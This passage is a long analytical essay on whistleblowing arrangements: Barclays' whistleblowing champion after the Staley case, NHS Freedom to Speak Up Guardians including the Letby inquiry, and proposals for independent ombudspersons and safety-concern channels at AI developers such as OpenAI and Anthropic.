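The board also received reassurance that proved misleading. In its 2016 annual report, Barclays says the audit committee compared the bank's whistleblowing processes and case volumes with those of 40 peer companies and concluded that they were appropriate. That comparison could not have revealed the search. As champion, Ashley was responsible for the whistleblowing system, and he also chaired the committee that assessed it, so nobody on the board was checking his work independently.

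Most of SYSC 18 took effect on September 7, 2016, a month after the search ended. Barclays had to have a champion that summer, but the detailed rules on internal arrangements did not yet apply. The case is therefore better evidence about the champion role than about the full set of rules.

### The fines and the special requirements

Staley kept his job. The Barclays board accepted that he had honestly believed the search was allowed, but gave him a written reprimand and cut his pay. Anna Birtwistle, an employment lawyer quoted in The Guardian's *Barclays whistleblower case sparks call*, found it hard to reconcile the board's continued confidence in him with its commitment to whistleblowing.

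In May 2018, the FCA and the PRA fined him a combined £642,430, about 14 percent of his relevant annual income, after an early-settlement discount. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he lacked integrity. According to the Bank of England, this was the regulators' first case under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes individual executives answerable for their conduct. New York's financial regulator separately fined the bank $15 million, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*.

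The requirements that the regulators placed on the bank may be more useful to other boards than the fines. Under the PRA's *Written Notice* (2018), Barclays had to report three figures for each year from 2018 to 2020, with the records behind each case:

1. The number of whistleblowing cases with allegations against a senior manager or director.
2. The number of times the bank had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower.
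3. The number of people who said that the bank had retaliated against them for whistleblowing.

Each year the champion had to sign a certificate confirming that the figures were complete and that the bank's controls met the PRA's rules. The PRA let the head of compliance or an executive director sign in the champion's absence, which is a weakness because the cases could be about executives.

The PRA imposed this after Barclays had hired the accounting firm Deloitte to review its system. Deloitte had found detailed policies and controls and recommended only improvements, but the regulator wanted evidence of how the policies worked in practice.

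### Evidence on whether the rules work

The yearly count of whistleblowing reports at the FCA and its predecessor rose from 138 in 2007/08 to 1,040 in 2013/14 and 1,340 in 2014/15. These figures predate the champion role, so they don't measure its effect. Because reports were already rising quickly, a further increase after 2016 would not by itself show that the new rules caused it.

Later totals would also be hard to interpret without internal figures to compare them with, as at the Millstone nuclear plant, and firms give those figures to their boards rather than publishing them. Barclays did publish one, reporting more than 500 concerns in 2016. It had about 120,000 employees, so that is roughly 0.4 concerns per 100 employees, about a third of the 1.19 median NAVEX gives for public companies in 2025. The gap may mean that staff were reluctant to report, or only that Barclays counted fewer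 personnel complaints.

The FCA has reviewed how firms applied the 2016 rules and published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, according to Kemp Little's *FCA reviews firms' whistleblowing arrangements*. Such a review can establish whether firms have appointed champions and trained their managers, but it is less suited to finding out whether a frightened employee would use the hotline.

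Evidence from whistleblowers themselves matters more, but there is less of it. Public Concern at Work, a charity that runs a whistleblowing advice line, told The Guardian in April 2017 that it had received 35 calls from the financial sector so far that year. It thought that the FCA's rules, including the requirement to appoint a champion, had contributed to a surge in interest. The calls show that people wanted advice, but not whether their employers listened to them or punished them. To find out, a survey would have to ask whistleblowers what happened in the year or two after they reported, and include those who had left the firm.

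One way to test the rules is to compare deposit-takers just below £250 million in assets with those just above it. These firms are similar, but only the larger ones must have a champion. If the role makes a difference, staff at the larger firms should be more willing to report and suffer less retaliation. None of the figures above can be used to make this comparison.

### A champion on an AI company's board

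At OpenAI, the natural candidate would be a member of the Safety and Security Committee other than its chair, Zico Kolter. Kolter would be a poor choice because some complaints would be about releases his committee had allowed. Another member would avoid the problem Barclays had with Ashley's two roles. The champion would not need to be an AI researcher, since the job is to judge how the company treats concerns, not whether they are technically correct.

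Anthropic could appoint an outside director and have that person report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the board. Reporting to the board alone would be a poor arrangement because two of the company's top executives sit on it.

| UK arrangement | What an AI company could do alone | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| A non-executive director answers for the system | Appoint one and publish the name | A regulator that approves the champion and can discipline him or her |
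| Annual report to the board | Adopt it, with a copy to trustees where they exist | An outside authority that can demand the records |
| Notice to the FCA of lost tribunal cases | Publish the number of retaliation cases lost or settled | A duty to do so when the figures are embarrassing |
| Staff can go straight to the regulator | Tell staff how to contact the California Attorney General or the EU's AI Office | A US regulator that supervises the developer continuously |
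| Special reporting after a failure | Count attempts to identify reporters every year | Anyone who can order it |

The personal risk to senior people would be the hardest part to reproduce at AI companies. A regulator fined Staley personally, and could do so whatever his board thought of him. Under SB 53, the penalty for breaking a safety framework falls on the company.

A champion at an AI company could prevent a repeat of the Barclays search by barring security staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter without written consent from both Compliance and the champion. The rule would have to apply to the chief executive and to leak inquiries like OpenAI's in 2026, which can use the same staff and methods. A champion at OpenAI could start by restoring the ban on identifying anonymous reporters from the company's 2024 policy.

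This kind of oversight would not have restored the skipped evaluation, because a champion who reviews the system once a year would learn about a Thursday release far too late. But the champion could set a standing rule that any concern about a test for a scheduled release must reach the safety committee within one working day.

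## Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in the NHS

Each National Health Service (NHS) trust in England, an organization that runs hospitals or other health services, must have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, who reports to the trust's board. Unlike the champions at UK banks, guardians deal directly with the staff who raise concerns. They cannot settle a concern themselves, so the outcome depends largely on the executives they take it to.

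### Mid Staffordshire and the Francis review

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital went without adequate food, water or basic care while Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran it, cut staff to save money. Helene Donnelly, an emergency nurse there, filed dozens of incident reports, some about colleagues who falsified waiting times to meet a government target. She later told a public inquiry that little came of the reports and that colleagues had threatened her.

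Robert Francis, the barrister who led the inquiry, criticized the trust's board in his 2013 report. The government then asked him to examine how the NHS treated staff who spoke up. In his Freedom to Speak Up review of February 2015, he recommended giving staff at every trust several people to turn to, including a guardian and a non-executive director. He also recommended a national officer to support guardians and question how trusts had handled particular cases. The National Guardian's Office opened in 2016, and from that October the standard NHS contract required trusts to have a guardian.

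Francis proposed that the chief executive appoint the guardian. A guardian who works at the hospital knows it well and can reach a ward within minutes, but the chief executive would be choosing the person who hears complaints about the chief executive's own decisions.

### Who guardians work for

Guardians are usually employees of the trust they serve, which pays them and decides how much time they get for the role. Some organizations use a commercial provider instead. Jayne Chidgey-Clark, the last National Guardian, described the system in a statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester. Her office trained guardians and wrote a standard job description, but it could not make trusts comply. Some trusts neither followed its guidance nor gave their guardians enough resources.

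A guardian is supposed to have access to the chief executive and to a non-executive director who acts as the trust's speaking-up champion. Andrew Morris, a director of NHS England, which oversees the health service, told the inquiry that every trust had such a champion but not every guardian had an open invitation to the board.

Other witnesses doubted that an employee could do the job. Narinder Kapur, a neuropsychologist who had himself raised concerns at a Cambridge hospital, said guardians face "a clear conflict of interest" if they stand up to management, and proposed that an outside body employ them. Bernadette Rochford, a guardian in Essex, said some guardians felt they had suffered for doing the job and had resigned as a result. WhistleblowersUK, a support group, had heard from guardians who felt bullied out of the role after trying to represent whistleblowers, and from whistleblowers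 who got little more from their guardian than general information and sympathy. But Morris thought the system had improved the culture of the NHS. Nobody gave the inquiry a measurement that would settle the question, and David Oliver, a hospital doctor who supports guardians, called the evidence of their success inconclusive.

### One concern, from first contact to board report

Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward notices that patients are arriving from intensive care sooner than the hospital's criteria allow, mostly on evenings when beds are short. Her manager tells her that the consultants, the hospital's senior doctors, decide on transfers. She then emails the guardian.

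They meet on Wednesday. The guardian thanks her, asks what she wants to happen and agrees to describe the transfers without giving her name. If she feared for a particular patient that night, the guardian would have to alert someone immediately.

Guardians do not investigate concerns themselves. A guardian who hears about a shortage of beds, for example, might take the concern to the deputy medical director, who can look into it or drop it. The deputy may say that everyone knows about the shortage and that the doctors are managing it. The guardian cannot overrule that answer, but can ask for reasons and then go to the chief executive or the non-executive champion. However, the chief executive may be the person who decided how many beds to keep open.

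Suppose instead that the deputy reviews a month of transfers, finds six that broke the criteria and asks for a second consultant's signature on future transfers. The guardian tells the nurse and asks whether she would speak up again. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes giving this feedback and making sure that someone responds to the issue as parts of the guardian's job. Such follow-up would have helped the engineer whose company skipped the hacking test, because the head of evaluations would have had to answer a person who kept asking.

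The guardian later presents a report to the board, often twice a year. It might list 55 cases, ten of them about patient safety, and include pressure on beds as a theme. The directors would not learn about the six early transfers unless he described them. But because he heard the nurse's account himself, they can learn more by questioning him than they would from a line on an executive's slide.

If the ward manager starts giving the nurse the worst shifts, the guardian can record this and raise it with an executive but cannot reverse it. UK whistleblowing law may protect her, but she would have to bring her own claim at an employment tribunal.

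### Cases since 2017

The numbers in the table come from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). Years run from April to March. "Detriment" is the NHS term for retaliation and other harm that people suffer for speaking up.

| Year | Cases | Anonymous | Patient safety or quality | Perceived detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 32.0% | 5.1% | Not available |
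| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 19.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 17.8% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Cases rose more than fivefold in seven years and then fell by 1 percent. The number of guardians also grew, from more than 1,200 in the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2023 to 2024* to more than 1,500 in its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). On average, each guardian handles roughly 25 cases a year, though many do the job part-time.

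The number of patient safety cases almost tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618, but their share of all cases fell because other subjects grew faster. In 2025/26, 41 percent of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behavior, and 41 percent involved the safety or wellbeing of staff. A case can count under more than one subject.

About one in eight cases raised with guardians is anonymous, compared with 55 percent of reports at the median organization in the NAVEX hotline benchmark. People who talk to a guardian can give their name to one person they have met, and most seem to prefer that to staying anonymous.

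The detriment figures count only what guardians recorded, so they probably miss people who lost a promotion a year after their case closed. The Independent reported that examples in the 2023/24 data included colleagues ostracizing people who had spoken up and managers giving them unfavorable shifts.

NHS caseloads give a rough idea of how many concerns a guardian at an AI developer might hear. NHS trusts reported 33,609 cases in 2025/26, or about 2.2 per 100 staff, since the English NHS employs about 1.5 million people. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would have about 112 cases a year, and about 20 would concern safety if the NHS share held. The hotline benchmark implied one product safety report every two years. Hospitals are unusual because most staff see patients, but many people at an AI lab also work directly on the product.

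### Why more cases and less confidence can go together

The annual NHS Staff Survey asks all staff, most of whom never contact a guardian, about speaking up. In the surveys of the early 2020s, about six in ten said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, and about half were confident that their organization would address it. These shares barely changed while the number of cases brought to guardians rose quickly. The survey's speaking-up score then fell to a five-year low in 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a law firm's summary of the inquiry's findings. The National Guardian's Office had already noted declining confidence that organizations would address concerns in its *Speaking Up annual data report published* (2025).

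People often go to a guardian because their manager has not dealt with a problem, so some of the rise in cases may reflect distrust of managers. Guardians can also make it easier to speak up without making change more likely. In the National Guardian's Office's 2023 survey of guardians, 66 percent said the belief that "nothing will be done" discouraged staff in their organization from speaking up.

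Successful cases are also less visible than failed ones. Suppose a trust with 5,000 staff has 40 cases one year and 110 a few years later, and deals well with half of them each time. The number of disappointed people rises from 20 to 55, and they are free to tell their colleagues, while confidentiality often keeps the trust from publicizing the successful cases. Confidence could fall even though the guardian is helping more people than before.

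Feedback from people who have used a guardian shows a similar pattern. The share who would speak up again fell by nearly ten percentage points in six years, but the share who definitely would not stayed at about 3 percent. Most of the change was to "I don't know", which 14 percent answered in 2025/26. Guardians received 10,387 responses, compared with 37,770 cases, and people unhappy with the outcome may have been less likely to reply.

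### The Countess of Chester Hospital

Lucy Letby was a nurse on the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital. Juries convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016, and she is serving 15 whole-life sentences, according to Channel 4 News' *How Lucy Letby’s hospital could have prevented some baby deaths*. She denies the crimes, and her lawyers are challenging the convictions.

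The Thirlwall Inquiry examined how the hospital responded to the senior doctors who suspected Letby. Lady Justice Thirlwall, the judge who led it, published her report on September 15, 2026. She did not re-examine the convictions. She found that suspicions about Letby arose after a baby's death in October 2015, and that moving her off the ward then would have prevented two later deaths and five attacks. She concluded that the hospital could have prevented three deaths and seven attacks in all.

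Tony Chambers, the chief executive, testified that he first learned of the doctors' concerns on June 29, 2016, five days after the last death (Moritz, 2024, BBC). By his account, their suspicions took about eight months to reach him. The hospital moved Letby to office work that July but did not ask the police to investigate until May 2017, according to LBC's *Three babies murdered by Lucy Letby could have been saved*.

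During those ten months, executives commissioned internal and external reviews, but none addressed whether someone was deliberately harming babies. The inquiry asked Ian Harvey, the medical director, why he had told consultants to stop an email chain about their concerns, according to BBC News' *Chambers finishes his evidence* (2024). The hospital investigated the doctors as part of a grievance Letby filed, upheld her complaint, and told three consultants to apologize to her. Chambers also asked the consultants to attend mediation with her, according to Patient Safety Learning, a charity.

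The directors heard mainly from the executives. According to Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, the board apparently accepted the executives' plan at an extraordinary meeting in July 2016. One non-executive director objected that Letby would be a risk to patients even under supervision, and raised this with the nursing director, but the others supported the chair, who thought the plan was sufficient. At a meeting in January 2017, the directors received an outside review with six items under the heading "immediate recommendations". According to the minutes, Chambers said there was "nothing immediate" in it. Moritz reported that Chambers denied making a false statement, arguing that an immediate recommendation requires action the same day.

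The board also lacked the figures to check what it was told, because it did not routinely receive information about neonatal deaths. Managers did not enter the problem in the hospital's risk register until July 2016, a year after the rise in deaths became apparent, and then scored the risk to the hospital's reputation above the risk to patients.

Thirlwall found that the executives' concern for the hospital's reputation contributed to the delay. The hospital did not properly apply its whistleblowing policy, Speak Out Safely, which left the consultants exposed to recrimination. Managers repeatedly replied that there was "no evidence" against Letby, according to Mondaq's *Learnings For Local Government From The Thirlwall Inquiry*. Thirlwall rejected that as a reason for inaction, because protecting patients does not require proof that a colleague is guilty.

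Counsel for the senior managers told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) that the managers accepted they could have asked the police for advice from the end of June 2016. She added that no guidance existed on what to do when such an allegation rested on a gut feeling. This is a fair point, since calling the police over a feeling may ruin an innocent nurse's life. The lack of guidance explains hesitation in the first weeks better than it explains why the hospital demanded apologies from the doctors months later.

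### The challenge to the convictions

Letby has twice failed to get permission to appeal. Her new lawyers have applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal. As of September 2026, it was still considering her application. Her barrister, Mark McDonald, said the inquiry was based on the wrong premise and had not properly considered an alternative explanation from nearly 30 experts. Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, has called her "probably innocent", according to Private Eye's *The Lucy Letby Case*.

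If the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, Thirlwall's estimate of preventable deaths would no longer stand, and the consultants would have accused the wrong person. Most of the findings about escalation would still hold, because in 2016 nobody at the hospital knew why babies were dying, and directors needed an independent inquiry whether the cause was crime, poor care or chance. Thirlwall refused the senior managers' request to pause her work, as HSJ's *Thirlwall* reported.

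The police are also investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers.

### What a guardian could have changed

Trusts were only beginning to appoint guardians when the consultants raised their concerns, so the case does not show how an established guardian performs. As senior doctors, the consultants could already speak to executives directly, and an ordinary guardian would have taken their concern to the same people. Chambers was both the trust's chief executive and its executive lead for safeguarding, so two of the obvious routes for raising a concern led to him.

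A guardian with a standing invitation to the board could still have told the directors in July 2016 that several consultants suspected deliberate harm and disagreed with the plan. When the hospital told the doctors to apologize, he could have reported to the non-executive champion that people who had raised a safety concern were suffering for it.

But the directors would also have had to act on what he told them, and in July 2016 most of them trusted the executives over a colleague who objected. Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, notes that non-executives typically work only three or four days a month. He criticizes Thirlwall for offering no remedy for the board's failings, although NHS rules make the board ultimately responsible for the quality of care. His criticism is slightly too harsh, since she wants boards to monitor all deaths of babies and children by March 31, 2027, according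 to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*. If the directors had received such figures in 2015, they could have asked about the deaths before any doctor had to accuse a colleague.

### The closure of the National Guardian's Office

The National Guardian's Office closed on June 30, 2026, three months later than first planned. Penny Dash, a doctor who reviewed the bodies responsible for patient safety, had recommended in July 2025 that trusts take over the office's responsibilities and that related national work move alongside other services for listening to staff. The government agreed that a separate office was no longer necessary, according to NHS England's *Future of Freedom to Speak Up*. The 2026/27 contract still requires trusts to have guardians.

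NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out where the work has gone:

| Function | Before | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and guidance | The Office, partly with NHS England | NHS England |
| Advice to guardians | The Office | NHS England |
| Training | The Office, which checked completion | NHS England supplies the first course, and employers are responsible for the rest |
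| Case data | Guardians sent figures to the Office | Employers send figures to NHS England |
| Register of guardians | Public national list | Each employer publishes its own contacts |
| Reviews of particular organizations or themes | The Office | Stopped |
| Checks on trusts | The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care, working with the Office | The Care Quality Commission, through its inspections |

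Critics have focused on the loss of independence. A petition, *Protect Patient Safety and closure of the National Guardians Office*, argues that the Office gave guardians the confidence and authority to act. Some respondents to NHS England's consultation feared that guardians would hesitate to ask a regulator for advice. The law also lets health workers report wrongdoing to NHS England, which has promised to keep its advice to guardians suitably separate from that role. Others welcomed the extra authority NHS England would bring.

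The Office could never compel a trust to act, and many of those consulted thought its reviews had not had the intended effect. Its closure therefore mainly deprives guardians of independent advice. A guardian in dispute with a chief executive now has to seek confidential advice from NHS England, which oversees the trust. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England, so these arrangements may have to move again.

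NHS England has paused national collection of data on speaking-up cases from general practices and independent providers for 2026/27. Organizations other than trusts supplied 11 percent of the cases in the last full year, so the new totals will not be directly comparable with the old ones. Trusts, rather than their guardians, are now responsible for submitting the figures, including the number of staff who say they suffered for speaking up.

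## Proposals for independent ombudspersons at AI companies

An ombudsperson is a neutral person outside the management line. NHS guardians come close to this role, although their own trusts usually employ them. No large AI developer appears to have an ombudsperson for safety concerns. The best-known proposal for something similar came in June 2024, when a group of AI company employees asked for reports to go to an independent body of experts as well as to the board.

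### The "Right to Warn" letter

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 others wrote to the companies building the most advanced models. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to commit to four principles:

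1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism.
2. Current and former staff will have a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. Staff may also raise concerns openly with these bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
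4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the second and fourth principles, the signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then. A company that built such a process would therefore get the first chance to fix a problem.

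In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, described how the second principle could work. In his example, an anonymous report goes at the same time to every director, to a regulator if the subject is relevant to it, and to a technically trained employee of a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power, so it would be too late for an executive to stop the report. His example of a bad channel is a phone line to a single director who can identify callers and suppress embarrassing reports.

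Saunders also suggested that the independent body could keep the details secret but tell the public that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. No internal channel at an AI company offers anything like this. His time limit is less convincing. In his example, the company has 30 days to say how it will address a concern before the employee may talk to a reporter. Under that limit, the engineer who learned on a Friday that nobody had scheduled a hacking test would still be waiting more than three weeks after the model's release.

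### What the companies adopted

In response to the letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was needed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, it also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, which directors and company safety leaders ran jointly at the time. Both were internal, so neither met the request for an independent recipient. Google declined to comment.

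The first principle has had the most success. OpenAI promised to drop its non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared, though AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports an exception for terms that bound both sides. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing similar terms from its standard severance agreements since June 1, 2024, and would not enforce the old ones. These changes were voluntary, and no law stops a developer from writing such terms again. When AIWI compiled its account, several developers, including Meta and xAI, had still not said publicly whether their agreements restrict safety reports.

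Companies have adopted about half of the second principle. SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel that reaches directors, and employees can report to regulators in California and the EU. But no developer appears to send employees' reports to an independent expert organization.

Progress on the third principle is harder to judge. OpenAI tolerated strong public criticism from its staff in 2026, then dismissed three researchers in a dispute over their outside contacts. No developer seems to have accepted the fourth principle, and OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

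### Later proposals

Most later proposals would strengthen the existing routes without adding an ombudsperson. The table includes the external auditors that AI companies agreed to work with in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) describes that commitment.

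| Proposal | Who appoints the recipient | Who pays | What the recipient can see | Whom the recipient can alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" letter | Not specified | Not specified | Whatever staff report | Not specified, but the board and regulators receive reports too |
| Saunders's example | A government body | Presumably the government | Whatever staff report, including secrets relevant to the concern | The public, without details |
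| AIWI's comments on OpenAI's policy | OpenAI, which would show that its Compliance team is independent | OpenAI | Internal reports and investigations | The board's safety committee |
| White House accord | The company chooses an auditor or evaluator | Presumably the company | Whatever the company agrees to | Not specified |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still pending in Congress, would protect employees after they report directly to the government or their employer, but it does not provide for an intermediary. According to AIWI, it would also let them take retaliation claims to open court even if their contracts require private arbitration.

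Pamela Mishkin's Coalition of Concerned AI Staff does not appear to have published a plan for an ombudsperson. A staff group could appoint one without waiting for the companies. Employees might trust that person more than a company appointee, but the ombudsperson would have no right to see a company's records or speak to its directors.

### Professional standards

Universities, companies and international bodies have employed ombudspersons for decades. The standards of the International Ombuds Association, their main professional body, rest on four principles:

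- **Independence.** The ombudsperson reports to the top of the organization and holds no other post that could create a conflict.
- **Impartiality.** The ombudsperson takes nobody's side, including the employee's.
- **Confidentiality.** The ombudsperson does not reveal who came or what they said without permission, except where there appears to be an imminent risk of serious harm.
- **Informality.** The ombudsperson does not conduct formal investigations, make binding decisions or keep records for the organization.

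If the engineer visited such an ombudsperson on the Friday before the release, he would explain which channels she could use and who would learn her name in each. With her permission, he could call the head of evaluations and ask whether anyone had scheduled the repeat test. If she refused because only about eight people knew enough to have complained, he would normally do nothing at the time, though he might tell the board months later that some staff felt rushed before releases.

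The exception to confidentiality for imminent harm would probably not help, because the missing test might have found nothing. Employees would soon stop going to an ombudsperson who broke confidence over every uncertain danger.

### Confidentiality and notice

A company is on notice of a problem once someone responsible for dealing with it learns of it. The company may then have a legal duty to act, and it can no longer credibly claim it did not know. Under the profession's standards, telling an ombudsperson does not put the organization on notice, which is a large part of why people feel able to talk. A channel to the board, by contrast, is meant to ensure that directors know about the problem and have to respond.

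This difference can hurt the employee as well as the public. If the engineer told only the ombudsperson and then lost her job, she would struggle to prove that her report contributed to the dismissal, because the company had never officially received one. The ombudsperson also may not be an eligible recipient under SB 53, since the role by design has no authority over her and no power to investigate.

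A company could separate confidential conversations from formal reports. An employee's first conversation with the ombudsperson would be confidential and would not count as a report. If the employee then agreed, the ombudsperson would deliver a written concern to a named director, and the company would accept in advance that this counted as notice and as a protected report. The employee would need to know before the first conversation exactly when the confidential stage ended.

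Courts may also force an ombudsperson to reveal what an employee said in confidence. Conversations with a lawyer are privileged, meaning that a court generally cannot force either person to reveal them, but US courts have not reliably extended this protection to ombudspersons. In *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas* (1991), a federal trial court in Missouri protected conversations with the aircraft maker's ombudsman. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), the federal appeals court that covers Missouri refused to recognize such a privilege, noting that the company had not shown that ombudsmen resolved workplace disputes better than other informal methods did.

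Ombudspersons usually protect the employees who consult them by keeping few notes and destroying them quickly. As a result, if three engineers mentioned the same skipped test over a year, there might be no record connecting their visits. An employee who expects a lawsuit gets stronger confidentiality from her own lawyer than from an ombudsperson.

### Boeing's ombudsperson

Boeing is the closest industrial example. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets certain Boeing employees check on its behalf that aircraft meet safety rules, although Boeing pays them and decides their promotions. An AI company's evaluators are in a similar position when their results go into a published safety report, except that they do not act for a regulator.

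Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later reorganized these employees' unit and gave them an ombudsperson for concerns about pressure from managers.

Congress ordered a review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that the reorganization had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. It also found that Boeing employees were unsure which of the company's reporting systems to use and when.

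These findings concern the whole arrangement, so they do not show how much the ombudsperson contributed. They do suggest that a sound ombudsperson's office can still leave staff unprotected. An ombudsperson may hear that an engineer has received a suspiciously low ranking, but someone else decides the ranking. At an AI company, the equivalent decision might be the size of an engineer's next share grant, and protecting her would mean letting someone outside her management line review it.

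### Third Opinion

AIWI offers a service called Third Opinion for insiders who are unsure whether a concern is justified. The employee asks a question anonymously on a secure platform without revealing confidential information. She and AIWI then choose independent experts to answer it.

The engineer could ask an expert whether a two-month-old test of a model's hacking ability still means much after further training has clearly improved the model's coding. She would not have to name the company, the model or the score. If the expert said the old result was worthless, she could write to a director with more confidence. If he said the margin was probably large enough, she might decide not to risk a report.

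The service only gives advice, so the company learns nothing unless the employee acts on the answer. The ban on confidential details also limits the questions employees can usefully ask. An expert can give a general view on old test results, but could not judge whether a particular monitoring system would catch a particular model without seeing both.

### Outside evaluators as a route for concerns

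Evaluators who work inside a company have access that Third Opinion's experts lack. At Anthropic, METR's staff get office space, hardware and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic barred its employees from telling METR's staff about model architectures because it considered that information especially likely to leak.

Under those rules, an Anthropic engineer could probably tell a METR evaluator about a skipped test. But a researcher who thought that a new architecture hid too much of a model's reasoning could not explain the concern properly without describing the architecture. Neither could be sure that the evaluator would tell the board, because METR's role is to assess the company, not to pass on employees' concerns.

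OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sam Altman promised on September 12 to follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the November agreements with four outside assessors fell far short of Altman's promise.

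Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

That rule helps OpenAI control who discusses its secrets, but it makes the assessors almost useless to an employee who wants to avoid management, because the company would learn that she had approached an assessor before she had explained why. OpenAI could fix much of this by having assessors notify a member of the board's safety committee instead. The company replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors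 can ask to speak to other employees.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI gives a different reason for his dismissal. Whichever account is correct, staff need to know what they may tell an assessor before they speak to one.

### Objections

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected strongly to the "Right to Warn" letter, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes him at length. Achiam thought that professions that manage risk generally need whistleblower protection, but that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous". He read the letter as giving safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He also feared that it would damage an unwritten understanding that staff could discuss AI risk freely in public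 as long as they kept company secrets.

His objection is strongest against the fourth principle, which covers publication. The second principle would send reports to a body that has to protect them. That body could still leak, and it would attract foreign spies if it received secrets from several developers. An ombudsperson can reduce the danger by recording only what a director needs to act. For the skipped test, this would be the test's name, the model version and the release date, none of which would help a rival build a model. Secrets are harder to remove from concerns about architectures, and the company might reasonably insist that the ombudsperson read those only on its premises.

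An ombudsperson could handle many reports without technical expertise, though critics could also doubt that he would understand the technical ones. For example, he could ask whether the company tested the final version of a model and insist on seeing the result. A dispute over whether a danger threshold is too high does need expert judgement, so he would have to consult people like the embedded assessors. He could also pass such a dispute to the directors unresolved, with both sides' arguments in their own words.

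Payment is a more difficult problem, because an ombudsperson whose salary and reappointment depend on the chief executive has reason to avoid criticizing the chief executive's decisions. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that only independent directors, or Anthropic's trustees, could remove the ombudsperson. Several developers could jointly fund one office so that no single company could cut the office's budget, but they might all prefer an office that raises few concerns. Government funding would avoid that problem, but a government can lose interest. England's National Guardian's Office closed ten years after it opened.

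The last objection is that an ombudsperson would duplicate existing channels. OpenAI's staff already have half a dozen places to take a concern. Boeing's experience suggests that adding another office can leave people less sure where to go, and many of the insiders AIWI interviewed already found their company's system unclear. An ombudsperson could reduce this confusion by being the one person responsible for telling employees which channel to use, who will read their report and whether the law will protect them if they use it. A company could create that part of the job quickly, before deciding who should pay for the rest.
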